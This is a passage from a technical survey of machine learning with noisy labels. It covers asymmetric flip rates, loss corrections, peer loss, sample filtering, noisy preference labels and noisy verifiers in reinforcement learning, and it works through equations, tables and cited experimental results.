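In the opening example, annotators miss 40% of the positives and never mark a negative as positive, so ρ₁ = 0.4 and ρ₀ = 0. The formula becomes q = 0.6p, which doesn't reach 0.5 until p is about 0.83. A classifier that picks the more likely recorded label will therefore call every item with p between 0.5 and 0.83 negative, even though each is more likely to be positive, and more data of the same kind won't change this.

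A symmetric correction at the average rate of 20% doesn't help either. It estimates the clean posterior as (q − 0.2)/0.6, which here equals p − 1/3.

| Clean posterior p | Noisy posterior q | Estimate from a symmetric 20% correction | Estimate from both rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
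| 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.13 | 0.20 |

The symmetric correction stretches every estimate away from one half, so it pushes the item at 0.7 further to the wrong side. Moving the threshold on q from 0.5 to 0.3 works instead. This requires knowing only the difference between the two rates, because their sum doesn't appear in the formula for the boundary.

The shift does not harm a flexible model if the ground truth is deterministic and both flip rates are below one half. In the example, every positive then has q = 0.6 and every negative has q = 0, so no item lies in the affected range. At ρ₁ = 0.6, every positive has q = 0.4 and the classifier labels every item negative, although a threshold of 0.2 would still separate the classes perfectly.

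### Choosing between models on noisy labels

A team can safely pick the model that disagrees least with a noisy validation set if the noise is symmetric, but may end up with the worse model if the noise is one-sided. The table compares two models on balanced data with ρ₁ = 0.4 and ρ₀ = 0.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positives missed | 10% | 30% |
| False alarms among negatives | 10% | 0% |
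| Clean error | 10% | 15% |
| Noisy error | 26% | 23% |
| Balanced error on noisy labels | 21% | 25% |

Model B has the lower noisy error because mistakes in the recorded labels cancel most of the error that misses would add. A model's prediction disagrees with the recorded label 60% of the time when it misses a positive and 40% of the time when it finds one. A given rise in the miss rate therefore adds only a fifth as much to the noisy error as the same rise in the false-alarm rate.

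The balanced error puts the models back in the right order. It is the average of two error rates, one among the items recorded as positive and one among those recorded as negative. Let a be the share of recorded positives that are truly positive, b the share of recorded negatives that are truly negative, m the model's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. The two error rates on noisy labels are

among recorded positives: a·m + (1 − a)(1 − f)

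among recorded negatives: b·f + (1 − b)(1 − m)

Averaging them gives

noisy balanced error = (1 − k)/2 + k · clean balanced error, where k = a + b − 1.

The noise changes m and f by the same factor, so a model with a lower balanced error on clean labels also has a lower balanced error on noisy labels. In the example, a is 1, b is 500/700 and k is 0.71.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved this and a similar result for ranking. A common measure of ranking is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. One-sided noise shrinks this probability's distance from one half by the same factor k, so a better ranking still has a higher value. For example, a value of 0.90 on clean labels becomes 0.79 on these noisy ones.

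The balanced error gives both classes equal weight even if one is rare, which may not match how harmful each kind of mistake is. A ranking doesn't provide a threshold for acting on the scores. A hospital with room for 50 follow-up appointments can take the 50 scans with the highest scores. But if it wants to follow up every scan with more than a 10% chance of a tumour, it needs both flip rates to work out that the matching threshold on q is 6%.

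### Filtering one-sided errors

A filter with a single keep rate also handles one-sided errors badly. Suppose the same one-sided errors occur among 500 truly positive and 500 truly negative items, and the filter drops the 20% of items with the highest losses within each recorded class, as Patel and Sastry's does. Within each class, every wrong label has a higher loss than every correct one.

| | Recorded as positive | Recorded as negative |
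| --- | --- | --- |
| Before filtering | 300, all correct | 700, of which 200 wrong |
| After dropping 20% of each class | 240, all correct | 560, of which 60 wrong |

The filter discards 60 correct labels from the positives, which had no errors, and leaves 60 wrong labels in the negatives, which had all of them. It should have kept 100% of the positives and 71% of the negatives.

Even a filter that removed exactly the 200 wrong labels would leave a bias, because it would keep 300 positives and 500 negatives from a dataset that was originally balanced. For an item with clean posterior p, the odds of a positive label in the filtered data would be 0.6p to 1 − p, so the classifier would call the item negative unless p exceeded 0.625. Weighting each remaining positive by 1/0.6 would correct this, but requires knowing the miss rate.

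With many classes, errors that all fall in one wrong class are also harder to separate from correct labels by loss. *Mitigating Memorization in Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that examples with such errors passed a small-loss filter even when other kinds of error were present. In one test, 24% of a class's labels went to a single wrong class and 2% to each of the eight others.

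Their remedy changes the score that the filter uses. If the network gives photographs labelled "cat" a high average probability of being lynxes, the filter subtracts part of each photograph's lynx probability from its cat probability before ranking, so a mislabelled lynx ranks lower. On three image datasets with pair flips, this gave lower test error than the ordinary filter at every noise rate Kong and colleagues tried.

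### Correcting with both rates

Natarajan and colleagues' unbiased correction also works with two different rates. With ℓ(+) for the loss under a positive label and ℓ(−) for the loss under a negative one, the corrected losses are

recorded positive: [(1 − ρ₀) · ℓ(+) − ρ₁ · ℓ(−)] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

recorded negative: [(1 − ρ₁) · ℓ(−) − ρ₀ · ℓ(+)] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With ρ₁ = 0.4 and ρ₀ = 0, a recorded negative keeps its ordinary loss and a recorded positive gets 1.67 · ℓ(+) − 0.67 · ℓ(−). In the dataset of 1,000 labels, the 300 recorded positives count as 500 positives and cancel 200 of the 700 recorded negatives. This restores the original balance of 500 to 500 without identifying which labels are wrong.

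*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini et al., 2017) extended the approach to any number of classes by using the whole transition matrix. Its backward correction multiplies the losses for all possible labels by the inverse of the matrix, which is the multi-class version of the two equations above. Its forward correction passes the model's predictions through the matrix and compares the result with the recorded label. Suppose annotators label 45% of lynxes as cats and 5% of cats as lynxes. If the model gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a lynx and a 10% chance of showing a cat, the forward correction gives a recorded label of "cat" a probability of 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5. Because this probability is 0.5 rather than 0.1, training on a recorded "cat" does little to lower the model's probability for lynx.

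The backward correction needs an invertible matrix and, like the two-class version, can produce losses with no lower bound. The forward correction avoids negative losses but relies on a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. Both need an accurate matrix, which for 100 classes has 9,900 free entries. Kong and colleagues note that such matrices can be inaccurate when there are many classes or the noise is heavy.

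### Losses that need no rates

Liu and Guo (2020), in *Peer Loss Functions*, found a way to cancel the effect of unequal rates without knowing them. Under class-conditional noise, the average loss on recorded labels has two parts. One is J times the clean loss. The other is the average over all items of ρ₁ · ℓ(−) + ρ₀ · ℓ(+), which depends on the model's predictions but not on the true labels. To remove this second part, peer loss subtracts the loss for a mismatched pair, made of the prediction for one random item and the recorded label of another. The mismatched pair contains the same unwanted part, so the subtraction leaves

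noisy peer loss = J · clean peer loss.

A model that minimises one also minimises the other if J is positive. The subtraction also removes any credit for guessing the more common label. In the running example, a model that always predicts "negative" agrees with 70% of the recorded labels, but it would agree just as often with labels taken from other items, so its peer loss is zero. Model A's peer loss is 0.26 − 0.50 = −0.24 and Model B's is 0.23 − 0.44 = −0.21, so peer loss correctly ranks Model A as better.

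However, when peer loss counts errors, it leads to the model with the lowest balanced error, not the lowest overall error. The two are the same only if the true classes are equally common. Liu and Guo prove that the extra error is at most the difference between the two classes' shares, or 40 percentage points for a dataset that is 70% positive. They also describe a weighted version that removes the extra error, but its ideal weight depends on the flip rates. Without the rates, they tune the weight on noisy validation labels, which can lead to choosing the wrong model.

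Balancing the recorded labels would not be a substitute. If a team discarded 400 of the 700 recorded negatives in the example to match the 300 recorded positives, about 86 of the 300 remaining recorded negatives would be truly positive, and the truly positive share of the dataset would rise from 50% to 64%.

Liu and Guo trained a small network on standard datasets after flipping 20% of the labels in one class and 40% in the other. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The comparison method is the two-rate correction, which received the true flip rates.

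| Dataset | Balanced: two-rate correction | Balanced: peer loss | Original: two-rate correction | Original: peer loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twonorm | 91.9 | 97.6 | 91.9 | 97.6 |
| Splice | 83.2 | 90.1 | 84.0 | 91.2 |
| Diabetes | 68.1 | 75.5 | 70.5 | 73.9 |
| German | 59.0 | 66.4 | 68.1 | 67.6 |
| Waveform | 89.0 | 88.1 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Image | 86.2 | 83.6 | 75.5 | 67.2 |

On balanced data, peer loss beat the correction on four of the six datasets, although it was given less information about the noise. Both methods are designed to produce a good classifier when data are unlimited, so the difference probably comes from how they perform on small training sets. Peer loss was less reliable when the datasets kept their original class proportions, and on the Image dataset it scored eight points below the correction.

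Asymmetric losses are named for a property of the loss, not the noise, and they can handle symmetric noise too. Zhou and colleagues define a loss as asymmetric if training on a mixture of labels for an item leads the model to predict the most frequent one with full confidence. The trainer doesn't need to know the flip rates, but the correct label must remain the most frequent one for every item. In the example, this works for an item that is certain to be positive, which has a positive label 60% of the time. It fails for an item with p = 0.7, which has a positive label only 42% of the time, so an asymmetric loss doesn't repair the shifted boundary.

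Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, turned squared error into an asymmetric loss. Squared error compares the predicted probabilities with a target of 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. Their version raises the target of 1 to a larger number, *a*, which no probability can reach, so training keeps pushing the model towards higher confidence. If 40% of a class's labels go to one wrong class, *a* must be at least 5, and at 45% it must be at least 10. Choosing *a* therefore still requires a rough upper limit on the noise.

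Wang and colleagues use earlier losses' results on CIFAR-10 to explain why they wanted a combination. With 20% asymmetric noise, one existing asymmetric loss reached 86.7% accuracy and a pair of complementary symmetric losses reached 88.6%. With 40% noise, the asymmetric loss reached only 60.9% and the pair 77.9%. They replaced one loss in the pair with their new loss, and report that the result outperforms earlier robust losses.

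### Restoring symmetry by swapping a pair

In preference labelling, a team can sometimes remove the asymmetry by showing each pair of responses in random order. Suppose annotators always choose correctly when the better response comes first, but wrongly choose the first response in 40% of pairs where the second is better. With random ordering, the better response comes second half the time, so the flip rate for every pair is 20%, whichever response is better.

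This can change which response wins. Suppose 60% of careful annotators prefer response A to response B. If A always comes second, annotators choose it only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so B appears better. If A always comes first, they choose it 76% of the time. Random order gives the average, 56%, so A wins. Symmetric flips at a 20% rate would give the same 56%.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for reward models in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. A reward model scores a pair by subtracting the second response's reward from the first's, so swapping the two responses and reversing the label leaves the training loss unchanged. Swapping half the pairs this way therefore gives an equivalent dataset in which both kinds of mistake have the same average rate. Random flips at that rate would give the same loss.

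The proof assumes that errors depend only on position and the correct answer, not on what the responses contain. Swapping rows after annotation can't remove a bias if the original order was related to the content. If a team always showed the longer response first, annotators who favoured the first position would also favour the longer ones, and the reward model would learn to reward length. Nishimori and colleagues motivate their method with an annotator who prefers GPT-4's responses to GPT-3's regardless of quality. Their result applies to that annotator only if the reward model can't distinguish the two models' writing.

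Biases towards length or style also remain when display order is random. If annotators wrongly choose the longer response in 40% of the pairs where the shorter one is better, they do so whichever response appears first. The longer response then gets a majority of the recorded choices even if only 17% of careful annotators prefer it.

Once position bias is symmetric, the losses designed for symmetric noise apply. Nishimori and colleagues tested some of these losses by training Llama-3.2-3B on 20,000 preference pairs and having GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with reference answers. On the UltraFeedback dataset with 40% of labels flipped, their sigmoid loss won 60.7% of comparisons. DPO won 55.5%, and rDPO won 55.2% even though it used the true flip rate. With no added flips, the sigmoid loss won 63.3% and DPO won 60.3%, a gap more than half as large as the one at 40%. The experiment added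 only symmetric flips, so it doesn't test whether swapping removes a real position bias.

### False acceptances and false rejections in reinforcement learning

A verifier can make the same two kinds of mistake, rejecting a correct answer (at rate ρ₁) or accepting an incorrect one (at rate ρ₀). Rule-based checkers tend towards false rejections. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of a mathematics dataset in which over 38% of the answers such a checker rejected were correct. Language-model judges are more prone to false acceptances.

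On average, correct answers earn J more than incorrect ones. Many teams train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the rewards of a group of answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ. The subtraction removes whatever part of the reward all the answers share. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of a correct answer over an incorrect one is then

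J/σ, where σ² = r(1 − r) and r = ρ₀ + J · (share of answers that are correct).

The share of accepted answers, r, follows the same formula as the noisy posterior. But GRPO training doesn't compare r with one half, so the shifted boundary that misleads a classifier doesn't affect it. If a verifier rejects 70% of correct answers and accepts no incorrect ones, a classifier trained on its verdicts would label every answer incorrect. GRPO would still make correct answers more likely, because their average reward is higher.

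Learning should therefore reverse direction when J passes zero. Below zero, incorrect answers earn more reward than correct ones, and training makes them more common. Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the test suites' verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives its accuracy after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs.

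| J | False acceptances (ρ₀) | False rejections (ρ₁) | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy barely moved at J = 0 and collapsed at J = −0.1. The collapse was much faster than the improvement at J = 0.3, and the small negative J doesn't explain that speed by itself. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written answers that exceeded the length limit. The training software gives these answers a reward of 0, which would have lowered J further.

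At J = 0.3, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. The formula may explain this, because σ depends on how often the model is right. The next table gives J/σ for the two verifiers with J = 0.3.

| Share of answers that are correct | No verifier errors | 70% false rejections | 70% false acceptances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13% | 2.97 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
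| 90% | 3.33 | 0.68 | 1.76 |

When most of the model's answers are wrong, as in this experiment, a verifier that rejects too many answers gives a clearer signal than one that accepts too many. The strict verifier gives few rewards, but only to correct answers, while most of the answers the lenient one rewards are wrong. The formula overstates this advantage for small groups. With eight answers per question and 13% of answers correct, the strict verifier rejects all eight 73% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Accounting for this reduces the strict verifier's advantage from the formula's estimate of more than twice the signal to about 25% more.

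The same formula predicts that false rejections become the more harmful error once the model is mostly right. Rad and colleagues also derive that, late in training, the remaining error shrinks as 1/t² after t steps if there are no false rejections, but only as 1/t if there are some. They cite this as support for their finding that false rejections do less harm, although it suggests the opposite. That finding comes from one small model with low accuracy, so it doesn't show that false acceptances are always worse.

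They also predict that noise with a positive J slows training without changing where it ends. Two passes through the data were too few to test this, and the noisy runs were still behind at the end. The prediction also assumes that nothing holds the model near its starting point. Many teams add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller J weakens the reward relative to the penalty, so noise lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

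### Correcting the verifier's reward

Cai and colleagues adapted the backward and forward corrections to this setting. The backward correction replaces the observed reward with (reward − ρ₀)/J. If ρ₀ is 0.1 and ρ₁ is 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Correct answers then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1 and incorrect ones average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

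The forward correction needs only the false-rejection rate, ρ₁. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ₁ and rejected answers a weight of ρ₁ − 1 (here 0.2 and −0.8). The average weight is zero for a correct answer and −J for an incorrect one. Training therefore makes incorrect answers less likely, which makes correct ones more likely because the probabilities of all answers add up to one.

Neither correction changes the average direction of a basic policy-gradient update. If the error rates are constant, the uncorrected reward already produces J times the clean gradient on average, because adding a constant to every reward has no average effect. The backward correction rescales the reward and shifts it by a constant, and the forward correction only shifts it. In standard GRPO neither would have any effect, since subtracting the group average removes the shift and dividing by the standard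 deviation removes the scale.

Cai and colleagues recognise this and feed the corrected values into training without the usual standardisation. In the forward version, they don't subtract the group average either, so training on a group of eight rejected answers now makes all eight less likely instead of having no effect. They argue that such shifts matter in practice because batches are small and the algorithm limits the size of each update. Their comparisons with ordinary GRPO therefore combine the effects of knowing the error rates and changing the normalisation.

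The gains were sometimes large. In one test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the verifier accepted 20% of incorrect answers and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. Accuracy fell after uncorrected training even though J was at least 0.35 for every format, and the analysis for constant rates predicts only slower progress in that case.

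Cai and colleagues also tested the forward correction with a real rule-based checker. They estimated ρ₁ during training by having a small language model review some of the checker's rejections. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the same six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Language-model judge | Rule-based checker | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
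| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 27.0 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 49.6 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 8.7 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 29.6 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the plain checker. Letting the language model overturn rejections without a correction lowered accuracy on three of the four models, which could happen if the language model also accepted wrong answers. The plain checker was slightly ahead of the correction on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B when the measure was whether at least one of eight attempts was correct.

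When the assumed rates were wrong, the backward correction performed well if they underestimated the total noise and got worse if they overestimated it. Subtracting a baseline cancels the estimate of ρ₀ in the numerator, leaving only the division by the estimated J. An overestimate of either rate makes that divisor too small and each update too large. The forward correction doesn't divide by J, and its accuracy hardly changed when the assumed ρ₁ ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 around a true value of 0.2.

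## When errors depend on the item or state being judged

Under class-conditional noise, annotators are equally likely to label any lynx a cat, whether the photograph is sharp or blurred. A network can learn how often they make this mistake, but not which lynxes they will mislabel, because nothing in the photographs predicts it.

This makes the assumption testable. In the earlier example with cats, lynxes and dogs, annotators mislabel 20% of the animals, so even a classifier that always predicted the true class would disagree with 20% of the recorded labels. If a network disagrees with far fewer than 20% of the labels it wasn't trained on, it must be predicting some of the annotators' mistakes.

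Chen, Ye and colleagues turned this argument into a statistical test in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (2021) and applied it to Clothing1M, a set of one million clothing photographs, many of them mislabeled, in 14 classes. They trained a network on half of the photographs and compared its predictions with the recorded labels of the other half. They estimated the transition matrix from a subset with corrected labels. If errors depended only on the class, this matrix implies that the network should have disagreed with at least 38% of the labels, but it disagreed with 16%. According to the test, the probability of such a result under the class-conditional assumption is below 10^−21,250. This calculation assumes that the estimated matrix is exact, but the matrix would have to be badly wrong to explain a gap of 22 percentage points.

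### Human mistakes compared with random flips

Wei, Zhu and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected human labels for images whose correct labels were already known. For CIFAR-10N, 747 online workers labelled the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers per image. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority label 9%. They also made a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, and 40% of its labels are wrong. For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image of CIFAR-100, and 40% of the labels differed from the official ones.

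The majority label was wrong 9.0% of the time, but it would have been wrong at most 8.3% of the time if the three workers had made mistakes independently and at the same rate on every image. Mistakes therefore fell on the same images more often than chance would predict. Some of this clustering came from the workers. Wei and colleagues divided the images into ten batches at random, so differences between the images can't explain why the error rate in one set of labels ranged from 13% to 28% between batches.

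To isolate the effect of the images, Wei and colleagues used a network trained on the correct labels to divide each class into five groups of similar images. They measured how often workers chose each label in each group, then did the same for synthetic labels with the same overall transition matrix. The synthetic rates barely changed from group to group, while the human rates clearly did. A test of the difference gave a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶, which probably overstates the evidence because the test used ten measurements of altered copies of the same images, and these aren't independent samples.

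Wei and colleagues then trained networks on both kinds of label. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each method gained when synthetic noise with the same matrix replaced the human mistakes. A negative number means the method did better with the human labels. Co-teaching+ is a later version of Co-teaching, and ELR (early-learning regularisation) discourages a network from departing from its earlier predictions.

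| Method | CIFAR-10N, first worker (17% wrong) | CIFAR-10N, worst (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100N (40% wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 6.0 | 9.0 | 1.2 |
| Forward correction | 4.8 | 7.1 | −0.1 |
| Peer loss | 2.4 | 4.7 | −0.9 |
| Co-teaching+ | 0.9 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| DivideMix | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| ELR | −0.8 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

Human mistakes did the most harm to ordinary training and to forward correction, which relies on a single transition matrix. On the worst set, forward correction reached 79.8% accuracy, two points above ordinary training. DivideMix reached 92.6% and lost almost no accuracy from the change to human labels. Filtering can therefore work on human mistakes, at least when the method also guesses new labels for the images it rejects.

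The worst set exaggerates the difficulty of real annotation, because choosing a wrong label wherever one exists concentrates errors on confusing images. The first column is closer to what a team would get from ordinary workers. The small differences on CIFAR-100N are harder to interpret, partly because some of its "wrong" labels aren't mistakes. For example, several photographs show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

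### Why networks learn these mistakes early

Small-loss selection relies on wrong labels being hard to learn. When mistakes depend on something visible in the image, a network can learn them as easily as the correct labels. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 cats, 450 of which have tufted ears, and annotators label 400 of the tufted cats as lynxes. The overall flip rate for cats is 40%. Once a network learns to recognise tufts, its predicted probabilities will match the label frequencies among tufted and untufted cats separately.

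| Cats | Recorded label | Number | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain ears | Cat (correct) | 550 | 0 |
| Tufted ears | Lynx (wrong) | 400 | 0.12 |
| Tufted ears | Cat (correct) | 50 | 2.20 |

A filter that uses the known flip rate keeps the 600 examples with the lowest losses. These are all 550 plain cats, correctly labeled, and 50 examples with wrong labels, so 92% of the kept labels are correct. But the filter discards every correctly labeled tufted cat, and the tufted cats that remain are all labeled "lynx". The next round of training will make the network more confident that a cat with tufted ears is a lynx.

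Chen and colleagues observed this early learning in experiments with artificial mistakes. They trained a network on correct labels and averaged its predictions over the whole run. Then they picked the images for which it had given a wrong class the highest probability, and relabeled them as that class. A new network fitted these labels more easily than the same number of random flips, and its best test accuracy was lower. On MNIST, its test accuracy began to fall very early in training. Stopping early, which helps under random noise, would therefore recover less of the lost accuracy.

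Wei and colleagues found the same with human labels, since networks became highly confident in wrong human labels more readily than in synthetic ones.

Removing every mislabelled example can still leave a biased dataset. If annotators had labelled all 450 tufted cats as lynxes, no tufted cats would remain. Under class-conditional noise, the correctly labelled cats are a random sample of all the cats, so with enough data every kind of cat remains.

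### What the labels can't reveal

Labels alone don't contain enough information to estimate a separate flip rate for each item. Suppose that, with unlimited annotators, 70% of an item's labels would be positive. Each row of the table fits that figure exactly.

| Explanation | Clean posterior p | ρ₁ | ρ₀ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly positive, with some slips | 1.0 | 0.30 | any value |
| Clearly negative, but misleading | 0.0 | any value | 0.70 |
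| Divided opinion, no slips | 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Divided opinion, some slips | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Class-conditional noise avoids this problem because the same two flip rates apply to every item, so labels for some items provide information about others. If each item can have its own rates, a team needs another assumption. If the ground truth is deterministic and annotators are right more often than wrong on every item, only the first row is possible. A team can't check either condition from the noisy labels.

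Most datasets also contain only one label per item, so the 70% has to be estimated from similar items. Wei and colleagues could measure mistakes within groups of images because they had the correct labels and assumed that images in a group share the same flip rates.

For preference labels, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculated how much a single recorded choice can reveal about a flip. Suppose someone knows that the true rewards of two responses differ by d, and that a flip is as likely as not. Even the best guess about whether the annotator's choice was flipped will be wrong with probability

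1 / (1 + e^d).

This is 27% with a reward gap of 1 and 5% with a gap of 3. Finding every flip among 10,000 comparisons would require every gap to be larger than about ln 10,000, or 9.2. At that gap, careful annotators would choose the better response 99.99% of the time. Mistakes are therefore hardest to detect on close comparisons, where people are most likely to make them.

### Preferences between clips

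In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent's reward depends on a model trained on the labels, so the location of the mistakes affects what the agent learns to do. Li and colleagues built simulated teachers whose mistakes depend on the two clips they compare:

- With distance noise, the teacher confuses clips that are similar. The similarity comes either from the raw states and actions or from a compressed version made by a neural network called a variational autoencoder (VAE).
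- With magnitude noise, the teacher makes mistakes on clips that differ greatly in one physical quantity, such as the torque on a robot's joints.
- With margin noise, the teacher gives the wrong answer on the pairs for which the reward model currently predicts the most similar rewards.
- Hybrid noise combines the margin score with distance or magnitude.
- Adversarial noise puts mistakes where a filter is least likely to notice them.

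They trained RIME, which drops or reverses labels to which its reward model assigns low probability, on three simulated robots and three robot-arm tasks. Each experiment had five runs, with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong. They also tested PEBBLE and two other algorithms that don't filter labels: RUNE, which encourages the agent to explore where reward models' predictions differ, and SURF, which adds labels from its own reward model. The table gives average final returns on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 40% of labels wrong.

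| Noise | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| Distance | 270 | 231 | 206 | 93 |
| Distance (VAE) | 212 | 239 | 323 | 75 |
| Magnitude | 114 | 135 | 123 | 136 |
| Margin | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Distance hybrid | 0.04 | 280 | 240 | 73 |
| VAE hybrid | 251 | 344 | 156 | 119 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 79 | 56 | 119 | 96 |

Results varied widely between runs, often with a standard deviation of around 100, so many of the differences mean little, but RIME's collapse under margin and distance-hybrid noise is too large to be due to chance. RIME did best of the four methods under uniform noise but learned almost nothing under these two patterns, while PEBBLE and RUNE still trained a robot that moved.

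The losses may explain this. When the reward model gives two clips nearly equal rewards, wrong and correct labels both have a loss of about 0.69, so the loss can't be used to tell them apart. The margin teacher is also wrong on all these pairs, so its mistakes reinforce each other. As the reward model learns from them, it may assign low probability to correct labels on other pairs, and RIME may drop or reverse those labels. PEBBLE can learn the wrong pattern too, but it keeps all the correct labels that contradict that pattern.

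Two behaviors can have similar predicted rewards but different true rewards. A reward model that has seen few labels may give nearly the same score to a robot that runs and a robot that falls. A correct label for that pair would improve the model a lot, but the margin teacher mislabels the pair.

Distance noise can do less harm than uniform noise. In Walker with 40% of labels wrong, RIME reached an average return of 360 under distance noise and 120 under uniform noise. Li and colleagues explain that similar clips usually earn similar rewards, so confusing them does little damage to the reward function. Reversing a choice between clips worth 50 and 51 points distorts the reward function much less than reversing one between clips worth 10 and 50, and uniform noise makes both errors equally often.

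This protection depends on the task. On Button-press with 40% of labels wrong, RIME's return was 548 under distance noise, 1,238 under uniform noise and 2,907 under magnitude noise. Distance noise probably did the most harm because two clips of a robot arm can look almost the same even though only one shows the arm pressing the button.

Across the three simulated robots, RIME did worse with structured mistakes than with uniform noise in 65 of 96 comparisons. At 10% noise it did worse in 20 of 24, so structured mistakes can matter even when they are rare. These counts are slightly biased toward that conclusion, because Li and colleagues chose the mixture for magnitude-hybrid noise separately for each robot and noise rate after trying several values.

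They also conclude that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings. The final returns support this only on HalfCheetah, where RIME had the highest average of the four algorithms in 4 of 28 settings with structured noise, compared with 15 of 28 on Walker and 20 of 28 on Quadruped. A team that knows little about its annotators' mistakes has no safe default, because the filter helps on one robot and badly harms learning on another.

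### A vision-language model as the teacher

Li and colleagues also used real mistakes from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both images and text. It compared images from CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and from a task in which a robot arm moves a football into a goal. For each teacher, they compared the results with those from uniform noise at the same error rate. Higher returns are better, and in CartPole the best are close to zero.

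| Task and teacher size | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole, 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Football, 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Football, 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Football, 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest teacher mislabeled nearly half of the CartPole pairs, but the agent still learned a usable policy. Most of the errors were on pairs of images in which the pole leaned at similar angles, so the teacher's labels still distinguished a nearly upright pole from a falling one. Uniform flips at the same rate left almost no information about either kind of pair, and the agent failed completely.

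With the two larger teachers, uniform noise gave the better result on CartPole, so the model's mistakes weren't harmless in general. No teacher produced an agent that solved the football task. In one example, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view. Each larger teacher's results come from a single run, so the comparison between teachers is unreliable.

### When the wrong answers come from the model

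A learner can also share its supervisor's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) tested whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels. One set of experiments compared equally accurate labels with different kinds of error. The strong model did much better with random errors than with errors it could easily reproduce from its own internal features.

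In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the most direct version of this problem is an answer key that contains the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, built such a key from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's wrong answers, removing any that turned out to be correct. They then trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 questions, sometimes mixing the wrong keys with correct ones.

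Compared with training on correct answer keys, training with every key wrong lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on the MATH-500 benchmark, 10.0 points on AIME competition problems and 8.5 points on AMC problems. The average drop across the benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. The model also wrote shorter answers.

Zhu and Kang attribute the damage to training that reinforces the model's existing mistakes. The model already tends to make the errors in the answer key, so it often earns reward for them and becomes more likely to repeat them. Its average reward was 149% higher on the noisy data, while the variety of its answers fell. Training failed differently when the wrong keys were random integers between 1 and 1,000, and the model's accuracy fell well below its level before training.

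A model trained entirely on its own mistakes solved more problems on the first attempt than it did before training, but the gain may come from learning the answer format rather than from learning mathematics. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format, and with several attempts per problem it did worse than it had before training.

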